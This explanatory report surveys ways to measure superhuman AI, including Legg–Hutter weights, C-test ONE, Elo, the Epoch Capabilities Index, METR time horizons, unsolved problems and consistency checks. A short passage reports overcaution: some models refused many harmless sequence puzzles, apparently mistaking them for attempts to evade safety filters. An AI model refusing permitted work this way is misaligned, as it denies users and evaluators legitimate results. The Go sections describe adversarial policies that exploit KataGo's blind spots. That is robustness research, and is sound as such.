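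If a simple algorithm outscored people, hardly anyone would call it superintelligent. Most would probably conclude that the measure had the wrong weights. Suppose the shortest program for the rules of chess has 1,000 bits. The weight of chess is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so beating the world champion would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Most tasks that people care about, such as translating a novel or diagnosing a patient, would need much longer programs. A million tasks as simple as chess would together contribute less than 10⁻²⁹⁵. An agent that could do them all would probably also do well in many other environments, but the tasks named in definitions of superintelligence would barely affect its score directly.

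### Two objections to the weights

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose the three environments in the example have programs of 1, 5 and 7 bits on a different reference machine. Their weights become 1/2, 1/32 and 1/128, and the AI now outscores the human by 0.466 to 0.435, although neither of them has changed and no program's length has changed by more than one bit.

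The choice of machine can change *K* by only a limited amount. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so *K* can rise by at most the length of the translator. The difference hardly matters when *K* is in the millions. But the weights are powers of two, so a translator of only 100 bits could change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

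Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They suggested allowing only very simple machines, and expected the choice among those to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant solution. In *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter strengthened the objection by showing that an unlucky choice of machine can make even AIXI behave very badly. They concluded that the measure is subjective.

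Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that no choice of weights is uniquely correct. One agent outranks another on every possible machine only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the example, the AI does better in one environment and the human in two, so either can rank higher, depending on the weights.

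The other objection is to favouring simplicity at all. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. An IQ test would mark 58 wrong, although the four numbers don't rule it out.

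*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on making decisions when data are missing, supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter give an example in which the razor fails. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. If the player says yes, the stranger hands over the note, except at the thirteenth, when he shoots the player instead. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer to the thirteenth question, because the player had no reason to expect the change.

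Most people would agree with them, but relying on simple patterns is sensible because simple patterns have usually held in our world. Mathematics alone doesn't tell us to weight all possible environments in the same way.

### A mathematical scale with a known human level

Researchers have measured the human level on one simpler mathematical scale, the number of bits it takes to record each character of a text. The better a person or program predicts the next character, the fewer bits it takes, so bits per character are an absolute measure of how well they predict. In 2007, according to Legg and Hutter, the best compression programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1. Language models, which learn by predicting text, have probably passed the human figure since then.

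Nobody concluded from this that they were superintelligent. Legg and Hutter had already doubted that a powerful compressor would be generally intelligent, observing that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world but that this knowledge would be little help in compressing an encyclopaedia. Marking the human level on an absolute scale is therefore not enough to identify superintelligence if the scale measures something too narrow.

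### Levin's Kt and the first C-test

Hernández-Orallo argued in 2017 that we can't get far in discussing the dangers of superintelligence without an effective way to measure intelligence. By then he had been working on such a measure for about two decades. In 1998, he and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test (C for comprehension), which consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. One of the easier questions is *a, d, g, j*, which continues with *m*. A harder one is *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, which continues with *g* because it alternates between two sequences, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other moving forwards two letters at a time.

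In an ordinary IQ test, the difficulty of a question depends on how many people get it wrong. In the C-test it depends on the program that generates the sequence. To avoid the problem that *K* is uncomputable, the test uses a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

*Kt* = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps the program takes)

where the program is the one with the lowest total. A program of 40 bits that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 40 + 10 = 50 bits. If a 45-bit program produces the same sequence in 8 steps, its total is only 48 bits, so *Kt* is at most 48.

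The logarithm makes *Kt* a measure of how long a blind search would take. There are about 2⁴⁰ programs of 40 bits, and running each for 1,024 steps takes 2⁵⁰ steps. Each extra bit of *Kt* doubles the work. Counting the steps also makes *Kt* computable. Once we have a program with a total of 50 bits, we can abandon any other program of 30 bits after 2²⁰ steps, because its total can no longer be lower, whether or not it would ever have stopped.

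The C-test also requires each question to have only one reasonable answer. The sequence *a, b, b, c, c* fails. It continues with *c* if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, but with *d* if the rule is to write *a* once and every other letter twice. The two rules are about equally short, so neither answer is clearly right. The designers accept a question only if no rule of similar length leads to a different continuation.

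### How C-test ONE works

Test writers usually need to know the answers, so they struggle to write questions for machines more capable than they are. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) avoids this problem by starting from the answer. Anyone with a calculator can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but finding the two factors of 8,633 takes longer. Similarly, a weak model can follow a rule to produce a sequence from which a much stronger model can't work out the rule. His new test, C-test ONE, is meant to grade machines that are more capable than both their examiners and all humans.

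The original C-test measured programs on a tiny imaginary computer. In C-test ONE, the reference machine is a language model and the programs are English phrases. The length of a phrase depends on the probability the model assigns to it, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits long. The running time is the number of tokens the model writes. The model is given the beginning of the sequence before it assigns the probability, so a phrase counts as shorter if the sequence already suggests it.

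The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A question had to get through four stages:

1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented a rule and wrote out the sequence. It produced 151.
2. Gemini followed each rule again several times from scratch. For 107 rules, it reliably got the same sequence.
3. Gemini looked for the cheapest wording of the rule and for rival rules that fitted the first few terms but then diverged. A question passed if every rival cost at least about 21 bits more than the correct rule, which is roughly the price of adding an exception to it. If some rival was too cheap, the question could still pass with more terms showing. This left 71.
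4. Qwen3-14B saw the beginning of the sequence and tried to continue it, either alone or with a hint. If it succeeded, the question was certified, and the cheapest successful hint determined its *Kt*. This left 51.

One of these questions begins *1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday* and continues through *salty* and *bitter* until *2 stars* comes up for the second time. The rule is to alternate between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to *sweet*, because only four tastes had appeared. The hint "basic tastes", which counted as 30.8 bits, didn't help. With the hint "5 basic tastes", which counted as 31.6 bits, Qwen3-14B gave the right continuation, beginning with *umami*, after 1,184 tokens. The question's difficulty is 41.8 bits, the sum of the hint's 31.6 bits and the base-2 logarithm of 1,184, which is 10.2.

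### What the twelve models could solve

Twelve language models then tried each question three times without hints. They had to give the next five terms correctly. On the question about tastes, 14 of the 36 attempts were correct, and the most common mistake was to return to *sweet*, as Qwen3-14B had done.

| Difficulty in bits | Questions | Correct attempts, all twelve models | Correct attempts, six strongest |
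|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that a harder question always had a lower success rate. With only 51 questions, the true value could plausibly be between −0.87 and −0.67. This is a good result for a measure that doesn't use any test-taker's score. Hernández-Orallo also defines each model's ability as the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time, and these abilities mostly agree with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a statistical scale based on many other tests.

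It is less clear that the theory behind *Kt* explains the correlation. The number of characters in Gemini's original wording of the rule gives a correlation of −0.68, which is nearly as strong. Leaving out Levin's logarithm of the running time gives −0.78, so that term has made almost no difference so far. *Kt* does somewhat better than the number of characters on the hardest half of the questions, where their correlations with the success of the six strongest models are −0.48 and −0.31 respectively. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more in future tests that require much longer reasoning.

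OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the twelve models. Its fitted success rate falls below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified question is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them the model's supra-intelligence window. This window shows that a model small enough to run on one modest graphics card can produce questions that a leading model mostly fails.

However, the window contains only ten questions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, and with so few questions its true success rate could be between 3 and 56 per cent. At least two of the ten also seem to have the wrong difficulty, because their rules include lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, that had to be spelled out for Qwen3-14B. The six strongest models solved one of these two questions on 61 per cent of attempts and the other on 78 per cent. GPT-6 Astra,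 which did well on ARC-AGI-3, did not take the test, so nobody knows how much of the window is above the best current models.

Refusals complicate the results too. Anthropic's models declined to answer many questions, perhaps because strange sequences look like attempts to get around their safety filters. Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass a refused question to another model, so some of the scores partly reflect the substitute's answers. Ignoring the remaining failures to answer doesn't change the overall correlation, but a refusal is weak evidence about whether a model could have solved the question.

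### Questions that get the wrong difficulty

An estimate of *Kt* can be too high because nobody can try every possible hint. If Gemini missed a hint that gives a lower *Kt*, the question is easier than its rating. Hernández-Orallo found that longer searches lowered the ratings of several questions.

The check for a unique answer has a similar weakness, because it covers only the rival rules that someone has thought of. One certified question has a low rating, but the models usually fail it. Its opening terms also fit a nursery rhyme, which is simpler than the intended rule.

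More seriously, a short rule can be almost impossible to discover. A hash function is a standard procedure that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. The sequence formed by the first byte of the hash of each whole number has a short description, so it could have a low *Kt*, but nobody could guess the rule from the numbers. C-test ONE avoids such questions only because Qwen3-14B can't calculate a hash unaided and so can't certify them.

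Hernández-Orallo is reluctant to remove questions just because no model can solve them. Removing them would make difficulty depend on the test-takers again, which he wants to avoid, and a stronger model might eventually find the pattern. He points out that the movements of the planets also looked chaotic until somebody found the right concepts. That is a fair reason to keep the questions, but keeping them makes the scale harder to interpret. If some 40-bit questions were easy and others insoluble, we could no longer tell from an ability of 100 bits which questions a machine could answer.

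### Human culture in the reference machine

Changing the reference machine had much less effect here than in the example with three environments. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-14B, and with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The twelve models ranked in nearly the same order under all three reference machines, with correlations from 0.92 to 0.99. Abilities were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B, but this resembles converting miles to kilometres.

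The agreement is encouraging, but the three machines are very similar. All are language models that learned from human writing, and two belong to the same family, so the same things are simple for all three. "Days of the week" takes only 26.3 bits after the beginning of the sequence about tastes, because people often write about the days of the week. An alien unfamiliar with the seven-day week and the Michelin guide would fail that question, however intelligent it was.

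People from different cultures might also disagree about it. One of Gemini's rival rules used the four tastes of older Western accounts, and another used the six tastes of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Six tastes might be the simplest reading for a reference machine trained mainly on Ayurvedic texts, and *umami* would then be the wrong answer. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the questions are in English and dominated by Western culture, and suggests changing the models to produce versions for other languages and cultures.

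C-test ONE keeps a human standard but uses it for a different purpose. Chollet uses people both to select the tasks and to set the level of performance. In C-test ONE, human culture determines which patterns count as simple, but no human score determines how hard a question is or where the scale ends. This seems a reasonable compromise, because most definitions of superintelligence concern tasks that people care about. It also avoids a fault of the Legg–Hutter measure, which gives those tasks almost no weight.

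SuperARC, a test for superintelligence that Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, also uses sequences of increasing complexity, but most are strings of zeros and ones, which keeps cultural knowledge out. Hernández-Orallo objects that the list of sequences is fixed and that the test doesn't require each sequence to have only one correct continuation. For example, 0110 could continue with another 0110, or with 1001 if the rule is to swap every digit so far. According to him, SuperARC's main finding is that language models asked for the rule behind a sequence usually give the equivalent of "print the sequence", which doesn't surprise him in such a narrow test.

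He designed a competing test, so his description may not be the most generous. But for a short binary string, simply printing it may be the best answer. Whatever the reference machine, programs of 10 bits or fewer can produce at most about one in 500 of the binary strings with 20 digits. Removing human culture from a test doesn't make it neutral, because someone still has to choose the machine used to measure the programs.

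Both tests consist of sequences, which is a bigger limitation than their choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter warned that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with a collection of algorithms for typical IQ questions and be useless at almost anything else. A specialised sequence solver could likewise score well on C-test ONE with few other abilities. Legg and Hutter also criticised the original C-test because test-takers only predict what comes next and never act, whereas success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo hopes to extend his method to small games, in which the player's actions would matter.

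### Where people would fall on the scale

No people have taken C-test ONE, so although questions above 190 bits are difficult for the strongest of twelve language models, nobody has shown that they are beyond humans. People did take the original C-test, and Legg and Hutter call the results "intuitively reasonable". But its questions had complexities of about 8 to 14 on a tiny imaginary computer, and there is no way to convert these figures into bits for a language model.

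The questions alone don't settle the matter. One that begins *yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5* has a difficulty of 50 bits. A patient puzzle-solver would probably notice that these are month names, reversed and cut to three letters, with a number added. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning both failed it when given it as an ordinary test question.

A question at 201 bits begins *h pct fat, he pct fat, li pct fat* and continues in the same way with *be*, *c* and *o*. The six strongest models got it right on 39 per cent of attempts. A person with a periodic table could convert the chemical symbols to their atomic numbers, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and might spot two doubling sequences, starting from 1 and 3. The full rule has further steps that matter later in the sequence, but it isn't obvious that a good human solver would fail.

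Finding out would take fairly little effort. At 15 minutes a question, all 51 would take a person about 13 hours. The researchers would have to decide whom to test and whether to allow reference books, which would make a big difference on questions about chemical elements or wire sizes. They could then mark the difficulty at which people succeed half the time.

A single mark might not describe people well. The ratings reflect the knowledge stored in Qwen3-14B, and a person's knowledge has different gaps. Someone who has never heard of umami would fail the 42-bit question about tastes but might solve a question about number patterns rated at 100 bits. If people's success didn't fall fairly steadily as the ratings rose, the scale could still rank language models, but it couldn't show how far above humans any of them were.

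## Scales built from contests, test statistics and unsolved problems

Nobody can calculate an exact Legg–Hutter score, and C-test ONE has no human level marked on it yet. People who compare strong AI systems therefore mostly use cruder scales built from results, such as who beat whom, how systems did on dozens of tests, how long a task would take a person, or which open problems a system has solved. In principle, all of these scales can measure performance beyond the best human's.

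### Chess ratings

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10⁻ᵈᐟ⁴⁰⁰)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 700 points gives 0.98. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a multiple of 10, a player with an expected score of 0.98 gains 0.2 points for winning and loses 9.8 for losing.

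An Elo rating has no fixed maximum, because anyone who keeps doing better than expected keeps gaining points. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the highest human rating on record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. The best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated 3558 in July 2020, 676 points higher. Chess programs have improved since, so the lead is now probably 700 or more.

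This subtraction is less meaningful than it looks, because Elo ratings work only as differences within a group of players who play one another. If the Swedish association added 1,000 points to every program's rating, the predicted results of games between programs would stay the same. Only games between people and programs can link the human list to the computer list, and the strongest programs now play almost entirely against other programs.

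Even a new series of games between people and programs would not measure the gap between them much more precisely. Over 100 games, a person could expect about 1.7 points against a program rated 700 points higher, and about 1 point against a program rated 800 points higher. One extra draw, worth half a point, would make up most of the difference between those scores. We can therefore be sure that the best programs are far stronger than the best people, but not that the gap is 700 rating points rather than 600 or 900.

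### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Elo's formula also assumes that playing strength is a single quantity, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. This doesn't hold in rock, paper, scissors, and it doesn't always hold in the board game Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. From those games alone, Elo's formula would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. Yet the attacker does not play Go well, and wins by tricking KataGo into serious blunders.

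The most effective trick is called the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until a move or two before it loses the ring.

People can learn the trick and use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine was the first player to do so. According to the same article, he is about a sixth-dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. A player of that strength would normally have no chance against KataGo.

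KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that this stopped the original attacker but not new ones. A newly trained attacker won 56 per cent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even though KataGo was using about a thousand times as much search per move as an earlier version had needed to play at a superhuman level.

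Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences. They trained a version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each, it learned to beat an attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat it again. KataGo became good at beating the attackers it had met, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power, won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting. They also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network. *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates its rating at 3877 on a scale for human professionals, comparable to the strongest of them, but the program consistently lost to a variant of the cyclic attack.

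The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the current KataGo may be harder to beat. However, nobody seems to have published a defence that works against newly trained attackers.

A Go program can therefore be superhuman on average without being superhuman in every game. It would beat any professional who played normally, but it falls into a trap that an experienced player can easily teach a novice to avoid. This matters for definitions that require a machine to outperform people at *all* tasks, because "protecting a ring of stones" could count as a task. It matters even more where someone would benefit from finding the machine's weaknesses, because its average performance against ordinary opponents is a poor guide to how it will do against someone determined to beat it.

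### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tasks are not contests, but a similar method works for ordinary tests. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which summarises an AI model's results on many tests in one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a test with difficulty *D* as

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵅ⁽ᶜ⁻ᴰ⁾)

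This is the same curve as Elo's, with the test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope, α, measures how sharply the test separates models near that level.

Nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together. Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on one test and model B scores 50 per cent on another. The two models can't be ranked from these results alone. Now suppose model C scores 90 per cent on A's test and 50 per cent on B's. If both slopes are 1, C's capability is 2.2 units above the difficulty of A's test and equal to the difficulty of B's. B's test is therefore 2.2 units harder than A's, and B is 2.2 units more capable than A.

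*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the scores a complete table would have contained. Epoch AI now sets the units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. In September 2026 it put GPT-6 Astra at 167.

The formula does not refer to people, so scores are not capped at human level. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that there is no maximum, as with Elo ratings, and that a value means nothing by itself. A score of 167 is therefore useful only in comparison with other scores.

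In practice, the index can measure superhuman systems only while people can find tests that those systems often fail and that someone can mark. Epoch AI gives the ARC-AGI test a difficulty of about 145 and a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a model at 167 should score 99 per cent on it and a model at 190 almost 100 per cent, so the test would barely distinguish them. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, so it could not rate a model that got everything right.

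Hard tests are also the most difficult to place on the scale. If every model scores close to zero, the results show that a test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. One of the hardest was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

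Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than their capability scores predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that involved images. But the index predicted most scores fairly well on tests that many models had taken, so one number reasonably summarizes how AI models compare with *one another*.

### Human experts on the index

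The single number works less well when people are added to the table. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups of people as if they were AI models and entered their published test scores. On the original scale, where GPT-5 had 2.81, the results were:

| People | Score | Compared with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Top performers | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5 |
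| Domain experts | 2.54 | Level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Average people | 0.55 | Below the best models since late 2022 |

The researchers got this sensible-looking order only after removing 8 of the 38 tests. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Most of the average human's scores came from common-sense tests, which people find easy but older AI models found hard. The experts' scores came mostly from difficult science tests. Because the method infers difficulty mainly from the AI models' scores, common sense counted heavily in the average human's favor.

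The top performer's score of 4.53 is especially uncertain. In the published table of technical tests, it depends on two scores of 90 per cent, one from the top player in a geography test and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The "top performer" is therefore a small set of the best human results rather than one person. The curve is also nearly flat at such high scores, so a small change in score greatly changes the estimate. On a test with a slope of 1, raising a score from 90 to 95 per cent adds 0.75 to the estimated capability, more than the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues say the best AI models gained in a year.

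A later version, from the summer of 2026, replaced the single number with separate scores for four abilities. The best models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, though the tests in that category mostly reward broad recall. In abstract puzzles, the best models were probably above the average person but below the experts. However, the researchers had results for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test. To get stable estimates, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, in four of the ten runs, the best models ranked below the average person at puzzles.

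Better data would help, because most of the human groups had only two to four scores in the first version. Researchers could give the same people easy and hard tests in several subjects. But people and AI models find different things hard, so a single scale may never predict the scores of both well.

### Levels based on how rare success is

Another approach is to keep the abilities separate and define the levels of each by how few people can reach them. Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which rates each test question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

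Each scale has a written guide that describes what a question at each level demands, from 0 for no demand to "5+" for a very high one. A language model uses the guide to rate each question. An AI system's results on thousands of rated questions then determine its level on every scale. These levels help to explain particular failures. For example, a system at level 4 in logic but level 2 in natural science will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in both, because its level in natural science is too low.

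As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to answer a question at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The scales have no official maximum, so they could be extended to cover superhuman systems. But there are only about eight billion people, so a question that only one of them could answer would be at about level 11. Higher levels can't be defined by the number of people who succeed. Someone would have to define them by other means or imagine a much larger population, as the AI Futures Project does with its parallel Earths.

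The factor of ten is also only a guess. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) compared it with results from school examinations and reasoning tests. The people who took these tests do not represent everyone in the world, since one of the examinations, for example, is only for 15-year-olds. Romero and colleagues therefore gave language models a description of the test-takers and their success rate on each question, and asked what proportion of the world's population would answer it correctly.

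The factor varied widely between scales. For knowledge, success at each level was about 5 times rarer than at the level below. For volume, roughly how much material a question involves, it was about 32 times rarer. Going up three levels therefore makes success about 130 times rarer for knowledge and 33,000 times rarer for volume. For comprehension the factor was about 1, so people found higher-level questions no harder. A system at level 4 on every scale could be exceptional by human standards in some respects and ordinary in others.

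The accuracy of these estimates depends on the language models' guesses about the world's population, which are difficult to check. Romero and colleagues tested the method by asking the models to predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, such as the younger participants. On a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, while the subgroup's own scores were off by about 7. On an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, however, the predictions correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted scores correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse.

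Estimating the success rate of all humanity is a much larger step than either of these tests. Most of the questions are also at the level of schoolwork or short reasoning tests, so they give little information about the highest levels of human ability, the levels that matter for superintelligence.

### How long a task takes a person

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes human professionals. A model with a two-hour time horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

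METR fits a curve like Elo's, using the logarithm of human working time as the measure of a task's difficulty. In its 2025 set of software and research tasks, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. At that rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 35 per cent of 24-hour tasks, and would reach 80 per cent success only on tasks shorter than about two and a half hours.

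METR said in May 2026, on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its latest figure within the reliable range is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a minimum of 16 hours. METR does not seem to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

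Longer tasks would extend the range, but the unit stops making sense once a task would take longer than a person's working life. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that horizons were doubling roughly every four months. If this continued, a 12-hour horizon would grow past 80,000 hours in a little over four years.

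Nobody could do such a task alone, so METR would have to measure how long it takes a group. Suppose 100 people finish a project in 1,000 hours. The task could count as 1,000 hours of elapsed time or 100,000 hours of total labor, and neither figure is how long one person would have needed. One person would have spent less time in meetings but might have had to learn several professions. Adding people could shorten the project without making it easier.

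The unit also fails for short tasks that nobody can do. A game against the best chess program can be over in an afternoon, but a person without a computer couldn't win one with any amount of time. For one test, METR divided the human time by the human success rate, so a one-hour task that half the people failed would count as two hours. If everybody fails, the calculation requires dividing by zero. A time horizon can show that a machine completes longer and longer human tasks, but not how far it exceeds people at tasks they can't do.

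Time horizons also rely on the length of a task being a good guide to its difficulty, and sometimes it isn't. METR found that the length of a video made little difference to whether models could answer questions about it. It also found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. A model therefore has different time horizons for different kinds of task, and a single figure describes only the kind that METR used to measure it.

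### Problems that nobody has solved

Researchers don't need a human baseline for an unsolved problem, because a machine that solves one has done something no human had done. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Astra's score of two against humanity's zero doesn't show that it is better than people at solving Erdős's problems, because Epoch AI chose only problems that people hadn't solved. People have solved hundreds of the others. Astra would also score zero on a set made up only of problems it had failed. It would be fairer to pay good mathematicians to spend a fixed amount of time on the same 68 problems and compare the results.

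A machine can also solve a problem before any human does without exceeding human ability. Suppose a machine had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Many people would have concluded that the proof was beyond human ability, because mathematicians had failed to find one for more than 350 years. But Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Many open problems have received far less attention than Fermat's, and some may be open only because few good mathematicians have tried them.

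Some problems listed as open have already been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's unsolved problems. It had found the solutions in published papers that the mathematician who maintained the list of problems didn't know about, which was useful but showed skill in searching the literature rather than in mathematics.

The number of solved problems is also a poor scale, because one problem may be a thousand times harder than another. Hernández-Orallo points out that statistical methods based on test-takers' results can't predict the difficulty of a question that nobody has solved. In Epoch AI's formula, if every score on a test is zero, the results fit any sufficiently high difficulty equally well. Mathematicians can judge which problems look hard, but they often misjudge the difficulty until they see the solution.

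In October 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than anyone could quickly assess. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI said that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so not all 722 should be counted as established discoveries. Even a correct result may be minor or already known.

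### When checking is easier than solving

Unsolved problems can test a superhuman machine only if people can recognise a solution. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose someone has 50 stones of different weights and wants to know whether some of them weigh exactly 100 kilograms together. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible selections, so finding one that works could take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed selection by adding up the weights.

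Checking a claim that no solution exists may be much harder. If a machine says that *no* selection weighs exactly 100 kilograms, the checker has no selection to add up and may need a long proof or a search of their own. Claims that an answer is the best possible can be hard to check for the same reason. A person can easily confirm that a delivery route is 90 kilometres long, but not that every other route is longer.

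Long mathematical proofs can be too hard for people to check, even though every step has to follow from earlier ones. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 per cent certain that it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales and his colleagues then spent more than a decade writing a version that a computer could check, and finished in 2014.

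Proofs in Lean avoid this problem because the computer checks every step, however many there are. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the original theorem. If a definition contains a mistake, a valid proof may prove something trivial. Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, so mathematicians could be confident in a machine's results even if it proved theorems far beyond human ability.

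Outside mathematics and programming, checking a solution is often slow or impossible. A proposed treatment for ageing might take decades to test. Nobody can rerun history to see whether a different economic policy would have worked better. When experts disagree about which of two legal arguments is stronger, there may be no right answer to compare a machine's judgement with. Unsolved problems are therefore a good test of superhuman ability in only a few fields, while the definitions of superintelligence cover nearly all fields.

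### Looking for contradictions

Even if nobody can check whether a machine's answers are correct, people can still check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and found contradictions in AI systems' answers on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. A chess program gave opposite assessments of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would improve and then worsen over the years, which is impossible. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's record.

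None of these checks requires knowing the right answer. Someone who doesn't know who should get bail can still see that an extra crime shouldn't help a defendant's chances. A weak examiner can therefore find mistakes in a much stronger system if they know how the answers to different questions should be related.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A chess program that rated every position equal would never give contradictory assessments of mirror images, but it would be useless. Failing doesn't show that a system is worse than humans, because people are inconsistent too, and the strongest chess programs beat every human player despite occasional contradictory assessments. Consistency checks can reveal faults in a superhuman system, but they can't measure how far above humans it is.

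*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how inconsistent a forecaster is by how much money someone could make, without risk, by betting against it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election and will buy bets at those odds. Someone can sell it a ticket on each candidate for 60 pence, with each ticket paying £1 if that candidate wins. The seller receives £1.20, pays out at most £1 and makes at least 20 pence whatever happens.

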